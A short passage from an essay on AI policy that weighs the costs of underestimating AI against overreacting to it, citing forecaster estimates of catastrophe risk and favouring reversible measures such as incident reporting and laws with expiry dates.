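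The effects of underestimating AI seem harder to reverse. A government can repeal a law, but it can't recall a model that anyone has been free to download, or undo a deadly accident. The median expert in LEAP put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people by 2100 at 10% if AI progressed rapidly and 2% if it progressed slowly. Forecasters on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first, which would make early skepticism less harmful if those disasters came early enough.

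Overreaction can leave lasting damage too. A company that can't build a data center in one country may build it in another and stay there, and an industry that shrinks to a few licensed companies may not open up again when the license rules end. The risk of damage depends heavily on the measure. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would be cheap, easy to repeal, and useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Banning new AI systems for decades would do much more harm if the fears behind it proved wrong. Legislators who are unsure can also give a law an expiry date, so that it lapses unless a later legislature, with more evidence about AI, renews it.
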